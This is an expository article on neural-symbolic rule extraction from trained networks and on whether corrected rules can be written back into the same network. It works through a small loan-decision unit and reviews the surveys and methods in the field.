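# Knowledge extraction and knowledge revision: can explanations be fed back into trained neural networks?

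## Extracting knowledge from a network and revising it

Knowledge extraction means stating in readable form what a trained neural network has learned. Knowledge revision means changing the network so that it embodies a corrected version of that statement. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted on examples, so nobody can look up what it has learned as they could look up a line of code. In *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, a survey of attempts to join neural networks with formal logic, Bader and Hitzler (2005) complained that the knowledge a network gains in training lies hidden in its structure and its numbers, "not directly accessible for analysis, reuse, or improvement". Extraction is enough for analysis, but improvement also requires putting the corrected knowledge back into the network.

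Researchers have worked on extraction since the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on feedforward networks alone, with the earliest method dating from 1988. Diagrams of the field often show extraction as one part of a neural-symbolic cycle, in which knowledge goes into a network, changes through training and comes out again, but practice has not covered the parts of this cycle equally. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) wrote that the explanation methods of the time gave people no way to act on what they had extracted, so someone who found an undesired property could only retrain until a good model turned up.

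### Units, weights and training

A network consists of units, or neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the design that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, this function outputs 1 (the unit "fires") if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 if not. Such units can do logic. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), a study of the two men's work, gives the simplest case, in which a unit with two 0/1 inputs, each with weight 1, computes "and" if its threshold is two and "or" if its threshold is one.

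Suppose a bank uses a unit with three inputs to decide on loans. Input *a* is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, *b* is 1 if the applicant has repaid an earlier loan, and *c* is 1 if the applicant owns a home. The weights are 2, 1 and 1, and the threshold is 2.5. The bank grants the loan when the unit fires.

Training sets those weights, so nobody at the bank needs to choose them. The bank's engineers start with arbitrary weights, feed in past applications and compare the unit's outputs with the loan officers' decisions. A formula called the loss turns the mismatch into one number, which is large when the outputs are far from those decisions. The training procedure then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this over many examples is called gradient descent. Backpropagation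 is the method of working out the directions layer by layer, from the output backwards.

A hard threshold makes training difficult because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight. Engineers therefore train with smooth functions. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the weighted sum of the inputs minus the threshold. It rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold.

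### What counts as an explanation

Extraction here means reading the bank's rule off the weights. Inputs *b* and *c* together contribute at most 2, so the sum cannot reach 2.5 unless *a* is 1. When *a* is 1, it contributes 2, and either *b* or *c* adds enough to reach 2.5. On 0/1 inputs, then, the unit computes "*a* and (*b* or *c*)", so the bank grants the loan to anyone with a steady income who has repaid a loan or owns a home. Extraction also works when the weights are not whole numbers. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) take a unit that fires when 1.15*A* + 0.95*B* − 1.05*C* reaches 0.52 and derive an equally exact formula: if *C* is 0, *A* or *B* must be 1, and if *C* is 1, both must be.

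*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule in general terms as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that whenever the input x meets the condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets the condition ψ. The rule applies to the network if no input breaks it. A rule can therefore apply to the network and still be bad lending policy, which is when somebody would want to revise the network.

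Explanations can also take forms other than rules. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods for finding human concepts in a network. For instance, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tested the statement "anything horse-like with stripes is a zebra" on an image classifier. They used detectors for "horse-like" and "striped" that they had fitted to the network's internal values, and obtained a degree of truth of 0.98 over 3,000 images. In language models, an explanation may be as narrow as the place in the network where a single fact seems to be stored. All of these count as extraction if the result is a readable statement about what that particular network has learned.

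The loan rule is exact because the formula and the unit agree on all eight combinations of inputs. Thirty inputs would make over a billion combinations, and Wurm proves that even checking one given rule against a network of a common modern type is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Researchers therefore often extract a surrogate instead, a simpler readable model fitted to imitate the network's outputs. The usual measure of its quality is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. The surrogate "*a*" (grant the loan to anyone with a steady income) matches the loan unit on seven of the eight combinations, a fidelity of 87.5 per cent. It is wrong only for an applicant with a steady income but no repaid loan and no home.

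Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built surrogates without examining the network's internals. Their algorithm, TREPAN, chooses inputs, records the network's outputs and grows a decision tree from them, expanding the tree where the estimated gain in fidelity is greatest. On four tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of new cases. On the heart-disease task, agreement was 94.1 per cent; the network classified 84.5 per cent of patients correctly and the tree 81.8 per cent.

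Those last two figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, and the two can differ widely. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs (fidelity) but only 0.67 against the real costs (accuracy). Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. Eshbaugh warns against taking a faithful surrogate for a good account of the world. For revision, fidelity is still the measure to start from, because correcting a network requires knowing what it does, including its mistakes.

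### Correcting the rule

Suppose a lending expert reads "*a* and (*b* or *c*)", objects that owning a home should not qualify anyone for a loan, and corrects the rule to "*a* and *b*". Write-back is the step that turns this corrected rule into a change in the network.

Moving the threshold will not do it. An earner with a repaid loan and no home produces a sum of 3, and so does an earner with a home and no repaid loan, so every threshold treats the two alike. A weight has to change, and the obvious candidate is the weight on *c*. Setting it to 0 gives weights (2, 1, 0), which satisfy the corrected rule. So do the weights (2, 1, 0.4), as the sums show:

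| *a*, *b*, *c* | Original weights (2, 1, 1) | Weights (2, 1, 0) | Weights (2, 1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3, fires | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3, fires | 3, fires | 3, fires |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4, fires | 3, fires | 3.4, fires |
| 1, 0.2, 1 | 3.2, fires | 2.2 | 2.6, fires |

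The last row is an applicant with a steady income and a home who has repaid a fifth of an earlier loan. With weights (2, 1, 0), the bank refuses the loan. With weights (2, 1, 0.4), it grants the loan because of the home, which the expert had struck out. Any weight on *c* from −0.5 up to just under 0.5 satisfies the corrected rule on 0/1 inputs, so the rule does not determine the network.

Fractional inputs are common. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most rule-extraction methods assume inputs in separate categories, so continuous quantities must first be divided into ranges. A rule about ranges doesn't specify how the output varies within each one. Adding more rules would not solve this. Wurm proves that if a network built from ReLU units (which output their sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise) computes anything but a constant, no finite set of ordinary if-then rules can uniquely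 identify the function it computes. The proof finds a small box of inputs in which the output varies but each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the inputs slightly within that box yields a different function, whose outputs there are all values that the original function already took there, so every rule that held for the original also holds for the new function.

Such differences may be large in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that in medical imaging, language processing and other fields, the same training procedure could return models that scored equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in deployment. Shi and colleagues found something similar on a small scale with two networks they trained on the same handwritten digits. Both were highly accurate, but they differed widely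 in how many pixels had to flip before the answer changed.

The revision method must therefore choose among the networks that fit the corrected rule, and a careless choice can break the rule. Suppose the bank's engineers replace the hard threshold with a sigmoid and take one training step on the case that the expert objected to: steady income, no repaid loan, a home, correct output 0. The sum exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so the output is 0.62. Under the standard cross-entropy loss, each weight falls by the step size times the error times its input. With a step size of 0.5, the weights on *a* and *c* fall by 0.31, to 1.69 and 0.69, while the weight on *b* doesn't change because its input was 0. The threshold rises to 2.81. The applicant in this case now scores 2.38 and is refused, as the expert wanted, but an earner with a repaid loan and no home scores 2.69 and is refused too. The unit now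 computes "*a* and *b* and *c*", which requires a home, the condition the expert wanted to drop. Further steps on the other seven combinations would repair this, if the engineers include them in the training.

Suppose the bank also uses the loan unit to choose people for a credit-card invitation, through a card output that fires when the loan unit fires and the person already holds an account. Setting the weight on *c* to 0 corrects the loan decision, but it also stops the invitations to account holders with a steady income and a home but no repaid loan, even though nobody had complained about those invitations. This unintended change in behaviour is a side effect of the revision.

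The engineers could have avoided it by leaving the shared unit alone and adding a separate loan output that takes the shared unit and *b* as inputs, each with weight 1, and has a threshold of 1.5. This output fires only when both inputs are 1, and "*a* and (*b* or *c*), and *b*" simplifies to "*a* and *b*". The invitations would go out as before. Whether this revision is better depends on what the bank wants from its invitations, which can't be determined from the corrected loan rule. If the bank meant the invitations to follow its loan policy, it would want them to change. The engineers could find this remedy only because they knew every output that uses the shared unit. In a network trained in the ordinary way, a piece of knowledge tends to be spread over many units that also serve other purposes.

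### Four substitutes for revision

Several other operations produce the answer the expert wants without revising the network. One can check for a revision by extracting the rule again after the change. If it is still the same network and the extracted rule is now "*a* and *b*", the network has been revised.

Correcting a surrogate fails the check because it leaves the network unchanged. If the expert crosses out "or owns a home" in a decision tree that imitates the network, the network's loan unit still fires for homeowners. The bank could replace the network with the corrected tree, but that would not revise the network, and the bank would have to accept whatever accuracy the tree lost in the imitation.

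Overriding an output is closer to what the expert has in mind. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) describes an overlay between a model and its users. A user sees a prediction with a rule that explains it and may amend either one. The overlay stores the amendment in a lookup table and, when a later case matches, alters the model's answer before returning it. The resulting loan decision is the same as with the separate loan output above. But the unit's weights stay at (2, 1, 1), so extracting a rule from the model again gives the old rule, and any other system that queries the model directly gets the old decisions. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) calls this kind of approach a "band-aid" and reports that results deteriorate once the behaviour users want diverges too far from the underlying model.

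An engineer with access to the network's internals can also change an activation, the value a unit outputs on a particular run. If the engineer forces the loan unit to 0 while the network processes a homeowner's application, that application is refused, but the next homeowner still gets the loan. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model editing, which modifies weights, from runtime interventions, which steer activations as the model runs. An engineer can apply the same steering on every run, but the weights don't change, so the effect lasts only as long as the steering is applied.

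Retraining from scratch does produce new weights. The bank relabels its past applications under the corrected rule, starts again from arbitrary weights and may well end up with a unit that computes "*a* and *b*". But only the training data ties this new network to the old one, so the card invitations, or any behaviour that the data left open, may change. Orgad and colleagues note that retraining a flawed model is expensive and risks other unexpected outcomes. Training that continues from the existing weights, by contrast, counts as revision when its purpose is to make the network fit a corrected statement.

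## What Bader and Hitzler ask of extraction and revision

Bader and Hitzler describe the neural-symbolic cycle as a loop between a neural network and a symbolic system, which holds rules in a formal language that people can read and write. An expert writes down existing knowledge about a problem as rules, even if that knowledge is incomplete, and a translation procedure builds those rules into the network. The network then trains on raw data. An extraction procedure derives rules from the trained network and returns them to the symbolic system.

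In the bank's loan decision, *a* is a steady income, *b* a repaid loan and *c* a home. The expert might start with the single rule "*a* and *b*". Bader and Hitzler describe a translation method, published by Hölldobler and Kalinke in 1994, that gives every rule its own unit. The unit for this rule receives *a* and *b* with weight 1 each and has a threshold of 2, so it fires only when both are 1. An output unit with a threshold of 1 fires when any rule's unit does. To make the network trainable, the engineers replace the hard thresholds with sigmoids and add a connection from *c* with weight 0. They then train it on old decisions, in which loan officers had also accepted a home in place of a repaid loan. The weight on *c* rises, and extraction afterwards returns "*a* and (*b* or *c*)", from which the expert learns something about the bank's own practice.

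Bader and Hitzler give two reasons for wanting knowledge in symbolic form. First, experts often know something useful before training begins, and rules let them use it to guide the learning. Second, learned knowledge is otherwise closed to "analysis, reuse, or improvement". Their example is TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself until it matched professional players. Its input units represent the board in a readable way, but its strategies are hidden in the weights. If someone could extract those strategies as rules, an inference engine (a program that draws conclusions from rules) could reuse them.

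### Four tests for extraction

In the survey's conclusion, Bader and Hitzler list four criteria for extraction methods: accuracy, efficiency, rule comprehensibility and soundness. They judged that "entirely satisfactory methods" by these criteria were "still to be found". They cover all of this in one sentence and don't define the four terms, so the definitions have to come from elsewhere.

Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define accuracy as the performance of the extracted rules on the original test data and distinguish it from fidelity. Bader and Hitzler do not list fidelity, and their "accuracy" could mean either.

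Soundness, in the sense usual in logic, requires every extracted rule to be true of the network. High fidelity does not guarantee it. The surrogate "*a*" matches the loan unit on seven of the eight input combinations, but is unsound because it gets the eighth wrong. The rule "if *a* and *b*, grant the loan" is sound because the unit grants the loan whenever *a* and *b* are both true. If the bank grants loans only under this rule, it also agrees with the unit on seven of the eight combinations. Its one mistake is to refuse the applicant with a steady income and a home but no repaid loan.

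For revision, this second mistake is worse. An expert who objects to lending to people because they own a home would read "*a* and *b*", find nothing wrong and leave the network unchanged, and the bank would go on lending to homeowners. The rules therefore need to be complete as well as sound, meaning that they cover everything the network does. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) describes the main difficulty of explainable AI as efficiently extracting knowledge that is compact yet correct and complete. Confalonieri and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, who found that completeness appeared to matter more than soundness for giving users a faithful picture of a system.

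Efficiency concerns the time and computation that extraction takes. A large number of inputs or layers is an obstacle. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019) reports work on deep belief networks, which have many layers. Extracting "and" rules from the first layer was fast and effective, but extraction from higher layers lost accuracy. Some researchers have responded by extracting rules only from chosen layers or modules, which is manageable but doesn't give a complete account of the network.

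### Comprehensible rules

Even exact rules can be hard to read. In his talk slides, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Background Knowledge*, Hitzler (2017) cites a result he published with Lehmann and Bader in 2010 about monotonic functions, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes an output from 1 to 0. Each such function has exactly one reduced set of rules without "not" that captures it, where "reduced" means as small as possible and free of redundancy. For the loan unit, the set consists of "*a* and *b* imply a loan" and "*a* and *c* imply a loan". Hitzler warns that such sets can become "large and messy" with more inputs.

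His remedy is background knowledge, meaning facts about the subject that people already have. Suppose extraction returns these two rules:

- p₁ and q imply r
- p₂ and q imply r

Suppose also that people know p₁ implies p and p₂ implies p. Then one rule, "p and q imply r", can replace both. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, suggest reading p₁ as "oak", p₂ as "maple" and p as "tree". If q is "bench" and r is the label "park", a single rule about trees with benches can describe a network that labels pictures of oaks or maples with benches as parks.

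Hitzler notes that once background knowledge is added, the simpler set of rules may no longer be unique and may not exist at all. Merging would fail, for instance, if birches were also trees but the network did not label a birch with a bench as a park, because the rule about trees would then be false of that network.

A merged rule can also hide what someone wants to correct. Suppose the bank's background knowledge counts both a repaid loan and a home as "security". The loan unit's two rules then merge into one, "grant a loan to anyone with a steady income and security". This rule is correct given the bank's definition, but it doesn't mention homes, so an expert who objects to counting home ownership can't see what to correct. The expert needs the unmerged rules, or at least the definition of "security". If the expert amends the merged rule, write-back has to translate the amendment into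 *b* and *c*, because the network has no input for "security".

### The criteria of 1995

Ten years before the survey, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed a more detailed scheme, later called the ADT taxonomy, for comparing extraction methods. *Understanding the data*, an overview of neural rule extraction, summarises several of its criteria, including expressive power (the types of rule a method can produce), rule quality (accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency) and translucency (how far the method examines the network's internals).

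Both lists include accuracy and comprehensibility. Efficiency is a property of the method, so it would not be expected among the qualities of rules. The difference that matters for revision is that Bader and Hitzler do not list fidelity, while Andrews, Diederich and Tickle do. Soundness covers part of what fidelity measures but is stricter, since a single counterexample makes a rule unsound, however high its fidelity. Confalonieri and colleagues, who use the same four qualities as the 1995 scheme, explain consistency as requiring rules to represent the underlying model precisely. They add that it usually has to be traded against comprehensibility.

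Extraction methods fall into two classes according to their translucency. As Confalonieri and colleagues explain, a decompositional method works from the network's structure and weights. It finds rules that approximate each unit, then combines them into rules for the whole network. This requires access to the network's internals, which its owner may refuse to protect intellectual property. A pedagogical method doesn't need this access, because it treats the network as an oracle and learns from pairs of inputs and outputs.

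The loan rule was extracted from the weights, so the method was decompositional. TREPAN, the tree-building algorithm of Craven and Shavlik, is pedagogical. Its trees use "m-of-n" tests, which an example passes if at least m of n listed conditions are true. A tree for the loan unit could test *a* and then check whether at least one of *b* and *c* is true. This is the same rule, but the tree doesn't show that the influence of *c* comes from a weight of 1 on a particular connection. A decompositional account is more useful for changing the network because it shows which weights produce the rule. However, Hitzler's slides describe one such method, the layer-by-layer weight analysis of d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), as possible in principle but intricate, with rules that are usually hard to understand.

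### No separate list for revision

Bader and Hitzler sort the field along eight dimensions, among them extraction versus representation and learning versus reasoning. None concerns the correction of a trained network, and they give no separate list of requirements for revision. They say that only a few systems combined representation, learning and extraction "in a meaningful way". Their example is CILP, which translates simple logical rules into a trainable network and extracts rules from it afterwards. A system could do all three and still offer no way to put a corrected rule back into the network it was extracted from.

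Extracted rules return to the symbolic system, and rules also enter the network from there, so a corrected rule has a path back. But the survey describes only how rules enter a network before training. The "improvement" in their complaint could therefore mean that engineers build a new network from the corrected rules, which would lack any knowledge that an incomplete extraction had missed. It could also mean that they change the network they already have, which is the only one of the two that counts as revision.

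Later authors came closer to requiring revision, though they seldom credit this survey for it. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, a 2017 survey by Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues including Bader and Hitzler, divides the cycle into four steps: translating knowledge into the network, learning, running the network and extracting knowledge from it. They write that extraction "facilitates maintenance and incremental or transfer learning". Maintenance suggests correction, but they do not add a step for it.

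Confalonieri and colleagues say more explicitly that people can use extracted rules to revise the background knowledge and then inject the revised knowledge back into the network. They credit the injection step to d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), whose paper supplied the extraction method for CILP, and to Ziegler and colleagues (2017). Their stated aim is to improve performance, which differs from making the network follow a particular correction. A corrected lending rule may well lower the network's score on past decisions if those decisions contain the mistake.

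They also credit Sarker and colleagues, generously, with a method that lets people act on explanations. Sarker and colleagues ran five small experiments on photographs labelled by type of scene, and assumed that a trained network had assigned the labels. A program called DL-Learner then searched for a description that fitted one group of pictures and not the other. In one experiment it separated eight market scenes from twelve pictures of warehouses and workrooms by the presence of a "sentient agent". One of the warehouse pictures showed a man driving a forklift, but he was missing from the list of objects in it. Sarker and colleagues suggest that a person monitoring such a system might notice the omission and try to correct the decision. However, their experiment included no trained network, and they propose no mechanism for revising one.

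Wagner and d'Avila Garcez make the clearest demand for revision, writing in their paper on interactive learning that the cycle should allow "targeted revision of the model". Nearly the same phrase appears in another of their 2021 papers, *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, where they attribute the cycle to d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay. By 2024, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, they had added "with very few exceptions" to their complaint that explanation methods leave people unable to act, and had made "knowledge revision" a keyword.

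### What the cycle implies for revision

One can still infer requirements for revision from the cycle by asking what must hold for a corrected rule to go back into the trained network and for the loop to continue. The five conditions below are inferred in this way, and Bader and Hitzler do not state them.

The correction must take effect in the network. If the expert changes the rule to "*a* and *b*" and the network still approves loans to homeowners, the two halves of the cycle contradict each other. The correction must also apply to applicants who were not among the examples used to make it, since a rule covers every case that meets its condition.

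Correcting one decision must also correct the decisions that depend on it. Suppose the bank opens a repayment account for everyone who gets a loan. In a symbolic system with this rule, correcting the loan rule automatically changes the account decisions. A network may have learned the two decisions separately, each from *a*, *b* and *c*. If the engineers then correct only the loan output, the bank will open repayment accounts for homeowners whose loans it has refused. Bader and Hitzler wanted something close to this condition for learning in general. They argued that initial knowledge and its logical consequences should help guide learning, and found that no system yet did this.

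A revision must preserve knowledge that the correction does not concern. Training is meant to add to what the expert wrote down at the start, and a revision that erased those additions would waste it. In the freshly translated network, each rule has its own unit, so an engineer can remove a rule by deleting one unit. This no longer works after ordinary training, because Bader and Hitzler write that the acquired knowledge is spread over the network "in diffuse ways", and finding the few units that carry a given piece of it may be impossible. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez warn that retraining commonly leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses things it had learned before. This condition is in tension with the previous one, since the repayment accounts have to change while unrelated decisions stay as they are. Formal theories of belief revision try to define what should change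 and what should stay.

The network must stay trainable, and the correction must last through further training. Bader and Hitzler observe that non-standard network designs make structured knowledge easier to represent but often lose powerful learning abilities. Freezing the corrected weights would also limit the network's ability to learn. But if the weights stay free and the training data still contain the old practice, further training can undo the correction. Suppose engineers have corrected the loan unit to weights (2, 1, 0) with a threshold of 2.5. They then take one training step, with the sigmoid and a step size of 0.5, on an old approval of someone with a steady income and a home but no repaid loan. The sum is 2, so the output is 0.38, while the recorded decision is 1. The step raises the weights on *a* and *c* by 0.31 each and lowers the threshold to 2.19. This applicant now scores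 2.62 and gets the loan again. An applicant with only a steady income scores 2.31 and also gets a loan, which neither the old rule nor the corrected one allowed.

Finally, somebody must be able to extract the corrected rule from the revised network. Otherwise, people can't check the revision in the terms in which they made it, and the next round of the cycle has nothing to start from. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez include such a check in their work on fairness. They look for bias with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed, and stop revising when a new SHAP explanation shows that the bias has fallen. The check's reliability depends on the extraction method. If the method returned only the sound but incomplete rule "*a* and *b*" both before and after the correction, the bank could not tell whether its network had changed.

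## The view that explanations can be read but not written back

Someone who extracts a rule from a network and finds it wrong may have no direct way to correct the network. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez complained in 2021 that the only remedy is then to retrain, and that the explanation influences retraining only indirectly, through the extra data people collect. At the bank, the expert could not give the network the corrected rule "*a* and *b*" (a steady income and a repaid loan). The engineers would have to gather more cases in which loan officers refused homeowners who had not repaid a loan, train on them and hope that the network learned the rule.

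Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, compare correcting a trained network with debugging an ordinary program, where a programmer can edit the faulty line. They write that nobody can edit a trained network that precisely, so data scientists have to retrain it from scratch. On this view, the neural-symbolic cycle stops at the corrected rule, which cannot be written back into the trained network.

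### Detail lost in extraction

An explanation is useful because it leaves things out and is therefore shorter than the network. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, describes a trade-off in which compact rule sets miss edge cases and larger ones become unreadable. Some missing cases are acceptable to a reader who only wants to understand the network, but they are a problem for write-back, because many networks fit the same corrected rule and the rule doesn't determine which of them to build.

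Many extracted rules also contain no information about the weights. Nearly half of the 132 extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed are pedagogical, meaning they use only the network's inputs and outputs, so their rules cannot show which weights to change.

The engineers could take the missing detail from the old network by starting from its weights and making the smallest change that satisfies the corrected rule. But that may not be the change the expert wants. The loan unit has weights (2, 1, 1) and a threshold of 2.5. If the threshold stays fixed and the engineers measure change as straight-line distance between sets of weights, the smallest correction lowers the weights on *a* and *c* by just over 0.25 each, to about (1.75, 1, 0.75). On 0/1 inputs the unit then computes "*a* and *b*". Yet the homeowner with a steady income who has repaid only a fifth of an earlier loan scores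 about 2.7 and still gets a new loan because of the home. Starting from the old weights makes revision possible, but somebody must still decide which kind of change counts as small.

### No single place to write

The engineers can correct the loan unit by hand because each of its inputs has one meaning. Ciatto and colleagues call this a local representation, in which every number stands for a clearly identifiable concept. In a distributed representation, a single number means almost nothing without the numbers around it.

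Suppose the bank's network has two extra units between the inputs and the loan unit, and each passes on its weighted sum unchanged. In a local version, one passes on *b* and the other passes on *c*, so the engineers can remove the influence of home ownership (*c*) by cutting one connection. In a distributed version, the first unit passes on *b* + *c* and the second passes on *b* − *c*. The loan unit gives *a* a weight of 2, the first unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, so it makes the same decisions as before. But no single unit represents home ownership. Deleting the first unit stops all lending, and deleting the second doesn't change any decisions. To get "*a* and *b*", the engineers must set both units' weights to 0.5, because half of (*b* + *c*) plus half of (*b* − *c*) equals *b*.

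They can work this out because they know what each unit computes. Ordinary training doesn't reveal this, and a practical network has far more units, many of which affect several outputs.

Designers have good reasons to accept this. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, discuss a network that looks at two images of handwritten digits and judges whether the first digit is smaller. The images enter as patterns over shared input units, and one output unit gives the answer for every pair, because a network with a separate unit for each possible pair would be impossibly large. If the network gets one pair wrong, there is no unit for that pair that an engineer could correct, and the weights behind the mistake also produce the answers for all the other pairs.

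Still, the argument from distributed representation is weaker than it first appears. In the example with two extra units, two coordinated changes produce an exact correction. Knowledge spread over many units can't be corrected in a single place, but a set of coordinated changes might correct it. Only experiments can settle whether someone can find the right set in a large network.

### Explanations with no inverse

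Many explanation methods do not produce a rule. Mileo (2023), in *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, writes that most methods in medical imaging either trace an output back to parts of the image or rely on attention, a measure of which parts the network weighted most. Such a method might highlight the area around a dog's paw, but a viewer cannot tell from the highlighting whether the paw's shape, its colour or its surroundings mattered.

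Mileo also mentions a network for diagnosing pneumonia that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. A highlighted picture could show a doctor this mistake, but if the doctor erased the highlight, no formula would turn the edited picture into a better network. The picture concerns one X-ray, whereas the network has to ignore the word on all of them. Numerical scores for the importance of each input have the same drawback, and correcting a surrogate leaves the original network unchanged.

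Extracted rules are closer to something a network could take in, but they often have the wrong form. According to Ciatto and colleagues, most extraction methods produce lists of simple rules about input features. Plain text would also qualify as extracted knowledge, but insertion methods need knowledge in a language that a machine can process. Almost half of the insertion methods in the review take knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as "aspirin treats headache". Slightly more than half of the insertion methods are designed to work with symbolic knowledge itself, for example by filling gaps in a collection of facts, rather than to correct a classifier's decisions.

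Write-back may still be possible without an inverse. A method could make small changes to the existing network, explain it again after each one and keep the changes that bring the explanation closer to the corrected version. This requires only a way to compare explanations. However, the explanation could improve while the behaviour doesn't. For example, the highlight on "portable" might disappear even though the network still uses the word.

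### Mileo's cycle

Mileo proposes a cycle with a place for human corrections. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. The cycle has five phases:

1. Extract knowledge from a trained network, as a graph of its activity combined with logical rules.
2. Check this knowledge against common sense and knowledge of the field.
3. Use the checked knowledge to generate explanations for experts, such as doctors.
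4. Let the experts add, remove or change rules in the logical layer, where the extracted knowledge now resides.
5. Insert some of the resulting knowledge into an untrained network, which then learns from data.

The fifth phase largely supports the view that explanations cannot be written back, because the experts' corrections change the logical layer and then a new network, while the network that made the mistake stays as it was. The new network is trained from scratch, so it has to learn whatever extraction missed from the training data. Mileo hopes for a symbolic representation so complete that one can move between it and the network "without losing information in the conversion". Starting again would lose much less if extraction became that complete, but today's compact rule sets are far from it.

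However, Mileo never claims that a trained network cannot be corrected. The reason for inserting knowledge during learning is to preserve its structure. Mileo argues that the two popular methods, converting knowledge into lists of numbers and building it into the loss, both destroy that structure. Preserving it requires explicit links from rules to concepts and from concepts to individual units. A network that has already formed its own distributed representation may have no units that can be linked to concepts this way. This supports the argument about distributed representation, but without a comparison between trained and untrained networks, inserting knowledge during learning remains a design choice.

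Ciatto and colleagues propose a similar loop with the steps train, extract, fix and inject. They write that the last step precisely edits the trained network, which would be write-back. But elsewhere in the review they place injection before or during training, so the loop can require the retraining it was supposed to replace. They offer the loop as a possibility and do not test it.

### What the reviews count

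The two reviews show that insertion has received nearly as much attention as extraction. Ciatto and colleagues found 132 methods for extraction and 117 for insertion. Stan and colleagues classified 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025, of which 79 concern extraction and 71 insertion. The remaining 123 are hybrids, in which symbolic reasoning is part of the network's computation. From 2023 onwards, insertion studies outnumber extraction studies by 42 to 35.

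These numbers do not measure write-back. Stan and colleagues' definitions require an extraction method to leave the network unchanged and an insertion method to act during training. Neither definition requires extracting a statement, correcting it and changing the same network to match the correction.

Neither review counts the systems that do both extraction and insertion. In their category lists, Stan and colleagues place only two studies under both headings, and even those two did not necessarily write a correction back. Combining separate methods would also take some work, because Ciatto and colleagues found runnable software for only 27 of the extraction methods and 60 of the insertion methods.

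This is weak evidence that write-back is rare, because neither review set out to find it. Ciatto and colleagues searched for phrases such as "rule extraction" and "symbolic knowledge" and took the first two pages of results for each search. They acknowledge that they may have missed work that uses other terms. Stan and colleagues give a similar warning about research from neighbouring fields. Both reviews could easily have missed a method for correcting trained networks if its inventors did not describe it in terms of symbols or rules.

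### Two strengths of the claim

The claim that write-back is missing can mean that no method for it exists. A single counterexample would refute this: a method that starts from a statement extracted from a trained network, takes a person's correction, changes that network's weights, and yields the corrected statement when extraction is repeated. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez offer a candidate in the same paper as their complaint, where they retrain an image classifier with a corrected rule as a constraint, so the claim is hard to defend in this form.

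A more cautious version of this view is that no general method can take any corrected explanation and return a network with guarantees about its behaviour. Individual successes, however many, would not refute this version. Refuting it would require a procedure that works for a broad class of networks and explanations, and a proof that the revised network satisfies the correction. Ideally, the proof would also limit how much the network's other behaviour could change.

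Existing methods for inserting rules suggest why this is difficult. D'Avila Garcez and Odense distinguish strong encoding, in which designers set the weights directly from the rules, from soft encoding, in which the network learns the rules through training. Strong encoding provably puts the rules in the network, but further training may erase them. Soft encoding lets the network learn from rules and data together, but the network often follows the rules only approximately, especially if the data contradict them, as the bank's old decisions contradict the corrected lending rule.

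Stan and colleagues write the usual objective for such training as L + λL<sub>sym</sub>, where L measures errors on the task, L<sub>sym</sub> measures violations of the rules, and λ sets how much the violations count. A larger λ enforces the rules more strongly and may reduce accuracy if they are incomplete or wrong. No value of λ guarantees that the network obeys the rules, so designers who need a guarantee must build the rules into the architecture, for example with an output layer that always selects exactly one category.

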